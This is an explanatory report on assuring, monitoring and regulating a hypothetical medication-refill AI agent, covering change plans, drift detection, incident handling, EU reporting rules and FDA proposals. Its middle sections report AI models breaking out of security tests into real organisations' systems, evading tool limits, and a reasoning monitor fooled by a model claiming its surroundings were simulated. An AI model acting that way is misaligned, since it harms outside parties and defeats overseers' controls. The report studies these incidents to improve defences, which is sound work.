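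The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make a listed change without a new application, provided that it follows the protocol and the change passes. According to the 2024 text, a significant change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's criteria, will probably need a new application. The text also recommends that the plan list a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, all within the device's intended use.

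*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan. UpDoc, the insulin app whose doses come from fixed rules, has one too. The FDA's summary lists changes such as new insulin products, more languages and new ways to import glucose readings, but it does not list a new language model. Every automated test must pass, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly.

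The refill agent's maker could write a similar entry for new generic versions of the 40 medicines. It knows what will change (a table of drug codes), what could go wrong (a code might point to the wrong strength), and which test would detect the error. An entry for replacing the model with the supplier's next one would be much harder to write, because that model may not exist yet and could differ from the current one in any behaviour. Tests written today would cover only the failures that people have already thought of, as OpenAI's did.

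The maker could still propose a conditional entry that allows a newer model if the whole product passes the R3 test, the non-inferiority test and a new round of attacks. That would be reasonable for an agent with four tools and a monitor, but much less so for a general medical assistant. It is unclear whether the FDA would authorise such an entry. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and changes no policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering options for handling changes, ranging from records in the maker's own quality system to authorisation before each change. The FDA also asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes to a supplier's model. Comments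 closed on October 19.

### Agents that learn in use

All these methods compare one fixed configuration with another. An agent that learns from its work, or just keeps notes, never has a fixed configuration for long. Makers of medical AI have mostly avoided this problem. *AEGIS* reports that they generally lock their products once they are on the market, and that even changes within an authorised plan require controlled validation. The FDA will consider plans in which software updates itself, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for such updates.

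An agent's memory can change its behavior even when the model stays the same. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. If the refill agent kept a separate memory at each of 1,000 clinics, there would soon be 1,000 different configurations. A clinic that receives 400 danger messages a year would need seven and a half years to collect enough for an R3 test of its own agent.

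The maker can release what the agent learns in ordinary updates instead of letting the agent change continuously. The agent proposes notes, but they take effect only after a clinician has reviewed them and the maker has tested the agent with the new set. Each note takes longer to become useful, but the maker again has a configuration it can number, test and roll back. For simple facts, such as a patient's usual pharmacy, the maker can instead limit the agent to a few fixed fields that code can check, and keep each patient's entries out of runs for other patients.

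If the agent may write free text to its memory and use it immediately, the maker has to show that the agent is safe with any note it might store. Testers can fill the memory with outdated, contradictory and malicious notes and repeat the tests, but this covers only a sample of the possible notes. The checks for R1 and R2 still hold if the monitor never reads the memory. R3 lacks this protection, because a single note such as "this patient often mentions dizziness" could lead the model to ignore the next report. The patient's record already contains what the refill agent needs for a renewal, so the maker has little reason to give it a memory.

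## How are agents monitored after release and incidents handled?

Even if nobody changes the refill agent's configuration, patients will start taking new medicines and clinics will replace other software. The maker needs to detect when any of this makes the agent less safe. In this example, configuration 8 now runs in 100 clinics and handles 10,000 requests a week, about 770 of which report a danger symptom.

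### A monitoring plan for the refill agent

The plan starts with the log. For each run, it should include the configuration number, the patient's message, every tool call and its result, every refusal by the runtime monitor, and the final action. It should also record what happened afterwards, such as a clinician returning an escalated case as routine or a pharmacist querying a renewal. Without this, the maker can't tell whether the agent did the right thing. The log contains patient data, so R4 covers it too.

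The maker then decides which signals to track and the threshold at which each one requires a response. It should set these thresholds before release, using rates from the trial period.

| Signal | What it may mean | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions the monitor refused | The model attempts more forbidden actions, or the record system has changed | Twice the trial rate over a day | Engineers read those runs the same day |
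| Escalations | The agent has become more or less cautious, or patients are writing about different things | 2 percentage points above or below the usual rate for a week | Repeat the fixed tests, then review a sample of runs |
| Clinicians' overrides | The agent escalates needlessly or renews wrongly | 1.5 times the trial rate over a week | Clinicians and engineers look for a common cause |
| Complaints and pharmacists' queries | A wrong drug or a missed symptom | One | A clinician reads the run the same day |
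| Confirmed misses of danger symptoms | The agent may no longer meet R3 | Three in four weeks | Send requests for the affected medicines to clinicians |
| A forbidden submission or data leak that got through | A control outside the model has failed | One | Send every request to clinicians |

The clinics receive about 3,080 danger messages in four weeks. In that time, an agent that misses 1 in 5,000 would reach three misses only about 2% of the time, while one that misses 1 in 1,000 would do so about 60% of the time. These percentages assume that somebody notices every miss. A lower threshold would catch a bad agent sooner but restrict a good one more often.

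The maker can respond by restricting the agent or rolling it back to an earlier configuration. Rollback helps only if the new configuration caused the problem. For example, if patients have started taking a drug with unfamiliar side effects, the old configuration will probably miss those effects too.

Good logs also help limit what has to be suspended after an incident. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend far more than they need to if they can't tell how far an AI incident extends. If every miss in the refill agent's log involved the same medicine, the maker can stop the agent from handling that medicine and leave the other 39 in service.

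### Which runs should people read?

An obvious plan is to have clinicians read 500 randomly chosen runs a week. Suppose the agent handles 1 run in 1,000 dangerously wrong. The chance that the sample contains none of these failures is

(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61

There would be about ten failures that week, and the clinicians would have a 61% chance of seeing none of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to read 2,995 runs, which would take about 100 hours a week at two minutes per run.

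Risk-weighted sampling directs the same review effort to runs that are more likely to contain failures. Code can flag runs in which two checks disagree, as when a word search found "faint" but the agent renewed anyway. It can also flag runs with a refused submission, a message from a relative, or a medicine the clinic has only recently started prescribing. If the flags pick out 400 runs that contain seven of the ten failures, clinicians can read all 400 and use their other 100 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 9,600. They would see seven failures a week instead of an average of 0.5.

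Because flagged runs are more likely to be bad, the maker has to weight each run by the number of runs it represents before estimating the agent's failure rate. A flagged run counts as 1, and a run from the random part counts as 96. A single failure in the random part therefore raises the week's estimate from 7 failures to 103, so the weekly estimate is too erratic to act on. Over 30 weeks, the random part grows to 3,000 runs and would typically contain about one failure, which corresponds to roughly three unflagged failures a week.

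The random part is worth keeping even though it finds almost nothing. It is the only check for problems the maker doesn't already suspect, since the flags cover only the ones the maker does.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the agent's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier test results less valid. A weekly sample of 100 random runs is too small to detect it reliably. If the agent normally handles 3% of requests wrongly (mostly needless escalations), the clinicians would expect three wrong runs in the sample. They would expect six if the rate doubled, but six can also occur by chance when the rate is still 3%.

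A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from week to week. The maker keeps a score that starts at 0 and never falls below it. Each wrong run adds 22 points and each correct run subtracts 1. The weights come from comparing how likely each result is at error rates of 6% and 3%. At 3%, 100 runs add 66 points and subtract 97, so the score keeps returning to 0. At 6%, they add 132 and subtract 94, so the score climbs.

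With an alarm at 120 points, the test takes an average of about 250 reviews, or two and a half weeks, to detect a doubled error rate. False alarms occur about once every 5,000 reviews, or roughly once a year. Lowering the alarm level would speed up detection but cause more false alarms. Unlike the sequential test for accepting a new version, this test runs for as long as the agent is in use.

Two and a half weeks is acceptable for needless escalations, but the same method would take far longer for rare failures such as missed danger symptoms. Signals that don't require a human reader are faster because they cover every run. Suppose the agent normally escalates 20% of requests, or 2,000 a week. Chance alone moves that number by about 40 either way, so a week with 1,800 escalations is a clear sign of change. The cause could be a change in the agent, but it could also be the flu season or a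 new clinic.

The scheduled test on fixed requests helps tell these causes apart. If the agent handles those requests as before but escalates fewer live ones, the patients' messages or the clinics' systems have probably changed. If its results on the fixed requests have changed too, the maker should look at the model, its supplier's settings and the tools.

### How well does monitoring work in practice?

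Failures can be very rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 500 outputs would contain no examples about 95% of the time. The true rate may be higher, since the figure includes only cases the monitoring detected.

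AI companies produce too many runs for people to read. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that leading companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during testing. People still have to act on the alarms, and they make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. The refill agent's maker should therefore have a second person recheck some dismissed alarms.

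NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and dividing responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. Dividing responsibilities is also a problem for the refill agent. The model's supplier can see changes to the model and the clinic can see what happens to patients, but the maker sees neither unless its contracts require the supplier and clinic to report them.

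### An incident from detection to correction

On a Tuesday in March, a pharmacist phones one of the clinics. The agent has renewed Maria Santos's blood thinner, but she has a hospital letter that says to stop taking it. Configuration 8 should have sent her request to a clinician because the letter arrived less than 60 days ago.

1. **Containment.** The clinic cancels the renewal and calls Maria. The maker's engineer on duty switches every request to clinicians, since a control outside the model may have failed.
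2. **Evidence.** The engineer saves the logs, the configuration and the record system's replies before anyone changes them.
3. **Scope.** The log shows that the search for recent letters returned nothing. On Saturday, the supplier of the record system began to file hospital letters under a new document type, which the rule doesn't recognise. The agent has handled 4,000 requests since then. Engineers find 160 from patients with a recent letter, and clinicians find 11 renewals of medicines that a hospital had stopped.
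4. **Notification.** Clinicians phone the 11 patients that day. The maker informs the other clinics, the supplier and, where the law requires it, the regulator.
5. **Cause.** The new document type triggered the failure, but the maker's own choices let it continue for three days. The rule treated "no letter found" as "no letter", and the contract didn't require the supplier to announce such changes.
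6. **Correction.** Configuration 9 recognises the new type and sends a request to a clinician if it finds a type it doesn't know. Engineers replay the 160 requests as a test, add them to the regression suite, and update the hazard analysis and the assurance case.
7. **Restart.** A manager who didn't write the fix decides when to resume, beginning with a few clinics.

The maker could have noticed the problem without the pharmacist. The letter rule normally escalates 4% of requests, and from Saturday it escalated none. An alarm for a drop in that rate would have gone off within a day. Alarms set only for increases would miss a safeguard that has stopped working.

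### The ten practices of October 2026

In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cyber security agency CISA, and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) published advice on such incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term the US government now prefers for AI. The last column below applies the ten practices to the refill agent.

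| Stage | Practices | For the refill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness. | Single-record credentials, and a drill in which staff switch every request to clinicians |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Alarms on the signals above, and a planted violation to test them |
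| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Saved logs, and a switch that works without the model |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | Replayed requests, then a restart in a few clinics |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Calls to patients, a report to the regulator, and a public notice |

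The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices.

Much of the technical advice is ordinary product security, such as least privilege and a list of permitted network addresses, but some is specific to agents. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, and should map the ways an agent could copy itself or communicate unobserved. Johnson reports that the agencies also caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI, and want executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

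The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. It also calls for organisations to prepare for near-misses, which could foreseeably have become incidents. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count as control incidents, because the attacker instructed the agent. A missed danger symptom probably doesn't count either, since the agent has failed to act rather than exceeded its authority. The refill agent's maker can use the ten practices for both kinds of failure, but needs a wider definition of an incident.

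Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the ten practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The eighth practice does concern affected parties, and the second includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But all ten are voluntary tasks for the organisation that runs the agent. A company whose systems an agent has entered depends on that organisation to notice, identify it correctly and get in touch. This can take a long time, as Anthropic's incidents in 2026 show.

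### Four break-ins during security tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had also broken into the systems of real organisations.

The tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. The unintended connection was a cause of all four. The table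 lists a further weakness in each case and the later change that addresses it most directly.

| Model | What it did | What else failed | How Anthropic found it | Relevant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs, and took credentials and user data | The prompt didn't say which systems were in scope | Search of 141,006 runs in July | Prompts must list permitted targets and actions |
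| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Nobody was watching the run as it happened | Same search | Software blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the intended one, and broke into one company before it stopped | The intended target was unreachable | Same search | Partners must confirm that each exercise is solvable |
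| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | The July search didn't cover its transcripts | Second look in August | A wider search of about 481 million transcripts |

Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on July 23. It stopped all its cyber tests that day, identified the three incidents on July 24, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the fourth incident dated from January. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

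Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 500 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them, and a random tenth of the runs would have missed all six about half the time. A live check on network traffic would have been much more useful, because no run in these tests should have reached an outside address. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was plenty of time to stop it.

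The wider search worked like risk-weighted sampling. A first scan checked the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result depends on the first scan recognising internet access and on Claude judging the transcripts correctly.

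Anthropic also tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning for recklessness and sabotage after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor classified the run as harming nobody. The refill agent's alarms should therefore depend on what the agent submits and where it sends data, whatever reasons it gives.

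Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. An early incident report should therefore state what happened and leave the cause open.

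Fixing the network connection would not have been enough in every case, because internet access was deliberately enabled in the AISI tests where Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests. For tests that need it, Anthropic now works with its partners to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope.

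### Unintended actions on real websites

A harmful action can also look ordinary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic notified the US government agencies that owned some of the websites. It judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins.

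In the web form case, the missing safeguard was a barrier between the model and live websites. A search for hacking could easily miss such a case, because filling in a web form is normal for an agent. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing its models' actions, and then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The refill agent's maker could have the same kind of incident if a test run sent a renewal for an invented patient to a real pharmacy. Test configurations should therefore have no credentials for real pharmacies, and an alarm should go off if a pharmacy receives any submission from a test configuration.

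### Reporting duties in the EU

In the EU, some reports are compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products that contain software, has required reports since September 11, 2026, though most of its other requirements start in December 2027. The AI Act has its own reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices with AI and systems used for tasks such as hiring.

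| Law | What the maker must report | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice |
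| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| AI Act | Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The AI Act's deadlines set the latest time a maker can report an incident. The maker must report as soon as it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first.

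Under the AI Act's original timetable, these duties were to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Makers of systems for the listed uses may need to check which date applies. For medical devices, the duties don't yet apply in December 2026 under either timetable.

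If the refill agent is sold in the EU as a medical device, neither law will cover most of its mistakes. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts products covered by the EU's medical device regulation. For such devices, the AI Act requires only reports of fundamental-rights breaches and leaves harm to patients to the device regulation. That regulation requires a report within 15 days of a serious incident, within 10 days if a patient dies or their health seriously and unexpectedly worsens, and within 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

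Other agents can fail in ways that neither law requires anyone to report:

- **Mistakes without an attack or a serious harm.** An agent that submits a form it shouldn't have may injure nobody and leave the security of the product intact.
- **Near-misses.** If a pharmacist stops a wrong renewal in time, no serious incident has occurred, even if the same fault affects every clinic.
- **Failures in testing.** The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A separate duty to report serious incidents applies to the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice gives them five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. That duty could cover break-ins like those in Anthropic's tests.
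- **Slow drift.** If an agent's miss rate triples across 100 clinics, each case may look like an ordinary illness, and nobody learns of an incident to report. The medical device regulation partly addresses this by requiring makers to report significant increases in less serious incidents, but a maker can report an increase only if it has been counting.

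## What do regulators accept for non-deterministic AI?

Before the refill agent can go on sale, a regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough for a product that may handle the same message in two different ways. The FDA described some possible answers in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, which includes 26 questions for the public. The paper is not binding, and the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. It sets no expectations for the evidence applicants should provide and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for review before release fit the FDA's existing processes, but the agency may need new powers to carry out the ideas for monitoring afterwards.

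Formal rules may be years away. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance took years longer. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. It authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress legislated for them.

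Regulators have made few decisions about generative AI that could serve as precedents. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees and counts UpDoc, the insulin app. But even UpDoc is of little help to the refill agent's maker, because UpDoc's doses come from fixed rules, while the refill agent's model decides whether to renew a drug.

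### The risk grid

The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid and to ask for more evidence as the risk rises. One axis measures how independently the function acts, in four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

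Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although it is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA judges an output by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. It is also considering whether functions for patients are riskier than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

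The refill agent's position depends on how its maker designs it:

| Version of the agent | Independence | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient when her tablets will run out | Information | Limited |
| Tells a patient who has fainted to seek care | Directs action | Severe |
| Prepares a renewal for a clinician to approve | Acts under supervision | Depends on the drug |
| Renews blood pressure tablets alone | Acts alone | Moderate to severe |
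| Renews blood thinners alone | Acts alone | Severe |

The planned product belongs in the last two rows. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives prescribing medication as an example of fully autonomous action. The maker could move the agent down the harm axis by removing blood thinners from its 40 medicines, or down the independence axis by having a clinician approve each renewal.

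How often a function fails doesn't affect its place on the grid. An agent that misses 1 danger message in 50 would be in the same place as one that misses 1 in 5,000. This makes sense because the grid is used to decide how much evidence to demand, and nobody knows the failure rate before testing. The medical software standard IEC 62304 likewise has makers assume that the software will fail.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns about the boundaries between their regions. If a small difference in description leads to a much heavier burden, makers may design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. For example, the refill agent's maker could add a one-click approval screen and call the agent supervised, even if clinicians approve almost everything without reading it. The FDA could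 counter this by asking how many deliberately wrong test renewals the clinicians catch.

The Chamber also wants objective criteria with worked examples. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each region of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. The FDA also hasn't settled which functions count as devices. The refill agent makes treatment decisions without a clinician, so its maker should expect the FDA to treat the agent as a device.

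### Ten things to test

The FDA's proposed review resembles how doctors are assessed. They take exams, work under supervision and face periodic reassessment, but aren't tested on every case they might meet. For a device, the exam would be "benchmarking", meaning large-scale tests without patients. Makers would test the finished product as they intend to sell it, so good results for the underlying language model wouldn't be enough.

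Innolitics lists the ten elements, and each maker would choose among them based on its product's intended use and risk. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the refill agent.

| Element | Test for the refill agent |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | A patient mentions fainting only in her third message |
| S.2 Staying within scope | A patient orders the agent to double her dose |
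| S.3 Knowing when it is unsure | The message and the record disagree about which drug she takes |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Two listed medicines interact dangerously |
| E.2 Gathering information | The decisive fact is in a hospital letter |
| E.3 Quantities | A record lists 500 mg where earlier ones listed 50 mg |
| E.4 Communication | A patient who reads poorly needs to understand why her case went to a clinician |
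| R.1 Robustness and repeatability | The same request arrives 20 times in different words |
| R.2 Differences between groups | Older patients describe symptoms differently from younger ones |
| A.1 Acting as an agent | The pharmacy's system times out after a submission |

The FDA would count needless refusals as failures under S.2 and needless escalations as failures under S.1, so an agent that passed every case to a clinician would do badly.

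A.1 applies only to agents. It tests whether an agent plans within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for a person's check before taking an action that nobody can undo. For the refill agent, the last requirement depends on when a renewal becomes irreversible. The clinic can cancel the renewal until the patient collects the drug, and the harm begins only when she takes it. The maker could therefore argue that the pharmacist's check at collection is the required stop, provided that pharmacists actually carry it out.

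Covington points out that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA asks whether agents need additional checks because they work through many steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review.

A good exam result is weaker evidence of untested abilities in a language model than in a doctor. A medical exam tests a small part of medicine, and examiners infer a doctor's other abilities from long experience of how human abilities go together. A doctor who can calculate a child's dose, for example, will almost certainly notice a tenfold error in an adult's. A language model may do the difficult task and fail the easy one. The Chamber similarly objects to the word "competency" because it implies general, human-like ability. It would prefer evidence about specific tasks, including where the device performs unreliably.

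Shared tests would let reviewers compare products, as Innolitics hopes. The FDA recognises that published tests can leak into a model's training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data. These organisations could prevent leaks by keeping the questions secret.

Lenz finds a more basic omission, which is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. A pass mark should come from the product's requirements, and Lenz thinks the question of how to write them should arguably come first. The refill agent's maker answers that question for its narrow product in R1 to R4, and the limit in R3 provides a pass mark for S.1.

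### Clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real care. It lists five ways to find out, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the agent on last year's messages.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The agent processes live messages, but its decisions have no effect. This is the trial period the maker already plans.
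3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors write to the agent with prepared symptoms.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the agent's handling of real cases.
5. **A prospective study.** Some patients' requests go to the agent, and researchers follow what happens to them.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Lenz says that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and that the methods have precedents in other devices. The difficulty will be choosing sample sizes, and the FDA wants advice on this.

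The choice of comparator could matter as much as the number of cases. When an output has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. If the median clinician misses 1 danger message in 50, an agent that misses 1 in 60 would do better but still miss nearly 17 times as many as R3 allows. The comparison would support a claim that the agent is no worse than current practice, but not that it meets R3.

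A language model may do some of the judging, but it must be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the device's model, because the FDA's rules on independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (quoted by Innolitics). If the refill agent and its judge used models from the same supplier, the maker would probably not meet this condition.

### Information about someone else's model

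A device maker that rents its model knows little about how the supplier built it. The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information about the model. Innolitics lists what the FDA has in mind, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its application. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and the maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.

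This would help the FDA's reviewers more than the maker, which can't use the supplier's secrets in its hazard analysis if they go only to the agency. Suppliers may also choose not to file, since they have what the FDA calls a "limited incentive to disclose". The refill agent's maker would therefore still need a notice clause in its contract.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

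The hardest question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release if the maker promises to monitor the product closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and checking for drift.

Innolitics has argued for this trade since November 2024, when its speaker proposed it at a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee. It argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it says, covers the current version and real patients, and can reveal failures nobody predicted, so the FDA would get more evidence and makers would spend less. The argument deserves an answer even though Innolitics sells regulatory services to these makers.

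Part of this argument is right. No affordable test before release would reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 danger messages, but a thousand clinics together would encounter it about four times a year.

But Innolitics also argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up pre-release evidence in exchange for monitoring it would have got regardless. The trade benefits patients only if it leads to monitoring that wouldn't otherwise happen and that the FDA can enforce. Lenz doubts that the agency will go through with the trade. FDA guidance already allows post-release data to fill some gaps in the evidence of effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the device centre has been reluctant to use this option.

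RAPS's *GenAI*, published by a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that more than 500 public comments offered competing views. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The Chamber wants requirements, including controls after release, to rise gradually with risk. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be reliable enough to support a review.

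Much of the disagreement is about who would do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers held responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Device companies may resist that. Healthcare Dive reported that an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices drew more than 100 comments, in which patients called for stronger reporting after release, while companies opposed new requirements and wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. Trading a lighter review for more monitoring only works if companies accept new monitoring duties.

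The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the supervising. This would be cheap, but a supervising model may miss the same danger symptoms that the refill agent's model misses.

**Rare harms.** Suppose the maker tests its agent on 299 danger messages before release instead of 2,995, and relies on monitoring after release for the rest. An agent that misses 1 in 200 danger messages, five times R3's limit, would pass the shorter test 22% of the time and practically never pass the full one. In 100 clinics that together receive 770 danger messages a week, that agent would miss almost four a week.

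If clinics noticed every miss, the maker would learn of the third one within a week. If they noticed one in ten, about 30 patients' symptoms would go unanswered before the third miss came to light, which would take nearly eight weeks. Starting with ten clinics would stretch this to a year and a half, but the expected number of misses would still be 30:

misses before the third noticed one = 3 / share of misses noticed

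A small release therefore protects patients only if the clinics check more carefully. If clinicians at ten clinics read every message, they will notice most misses and can usually act before the patient is harmed.

**Delayed harms.** Some medicines can slowly damage the kidneys, so patients need regular blood tests. Suppose the agent renews such a medicine despite an overdue test in 1 of every 1,000 requests, and the damage takes a year to show. At 10,000 requests a week, the agent would make about 520 of these renewals before any injury appeared in monitoring data. The maker could avoid the wait by monitoring overdue tests instead of injuries, but only if someone had thought of this hazard beforehand.

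**Irreversible harms.** Monitoring may detect a leaked record within minutes, but it can't undo the disclosure, so the maker needs its evidence for R4 before release. Reviewing the single-record credential costs far less than a clinical study, so the maker would gain little by postponing it.

Needless escalations suit the trade much better because they are common, clinicians notice them the same day, and each takes a few minutes to handle. The FDA could therefore decide separately for each kind of harm instead of once for the whole device. It could let the maker establish the rate of needless escalations once the device is in use, and still require the full R3 test and the security evidence before release.

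### The EU's draft rule for drug factories

European regulators have proposed a much stricter rule for medicine factories. Inspectors judge these factories against the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making each batch of a medicine as good as the last. Annex 22, a draft addition to the guide from July 2025, covers AI in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability.

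According to Digital Journal's summary of the draft, critical applications may use only static, deterministic models, which don't learn in use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and language models may do only non-critical work, with a person overseeing them. For example, a static image classifier that passes its tests could reject vials that contain glass particles. A language model could draft a training document for someone to correct, but it couldn't decide whether to release a batch.

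The rule lets an inspector repeat a decision and get the same result, and it lets an investigator reconstruct what happened to a bad batch. Factories also have alternatives in the conventional software and trained staff they have long used for these decisions.

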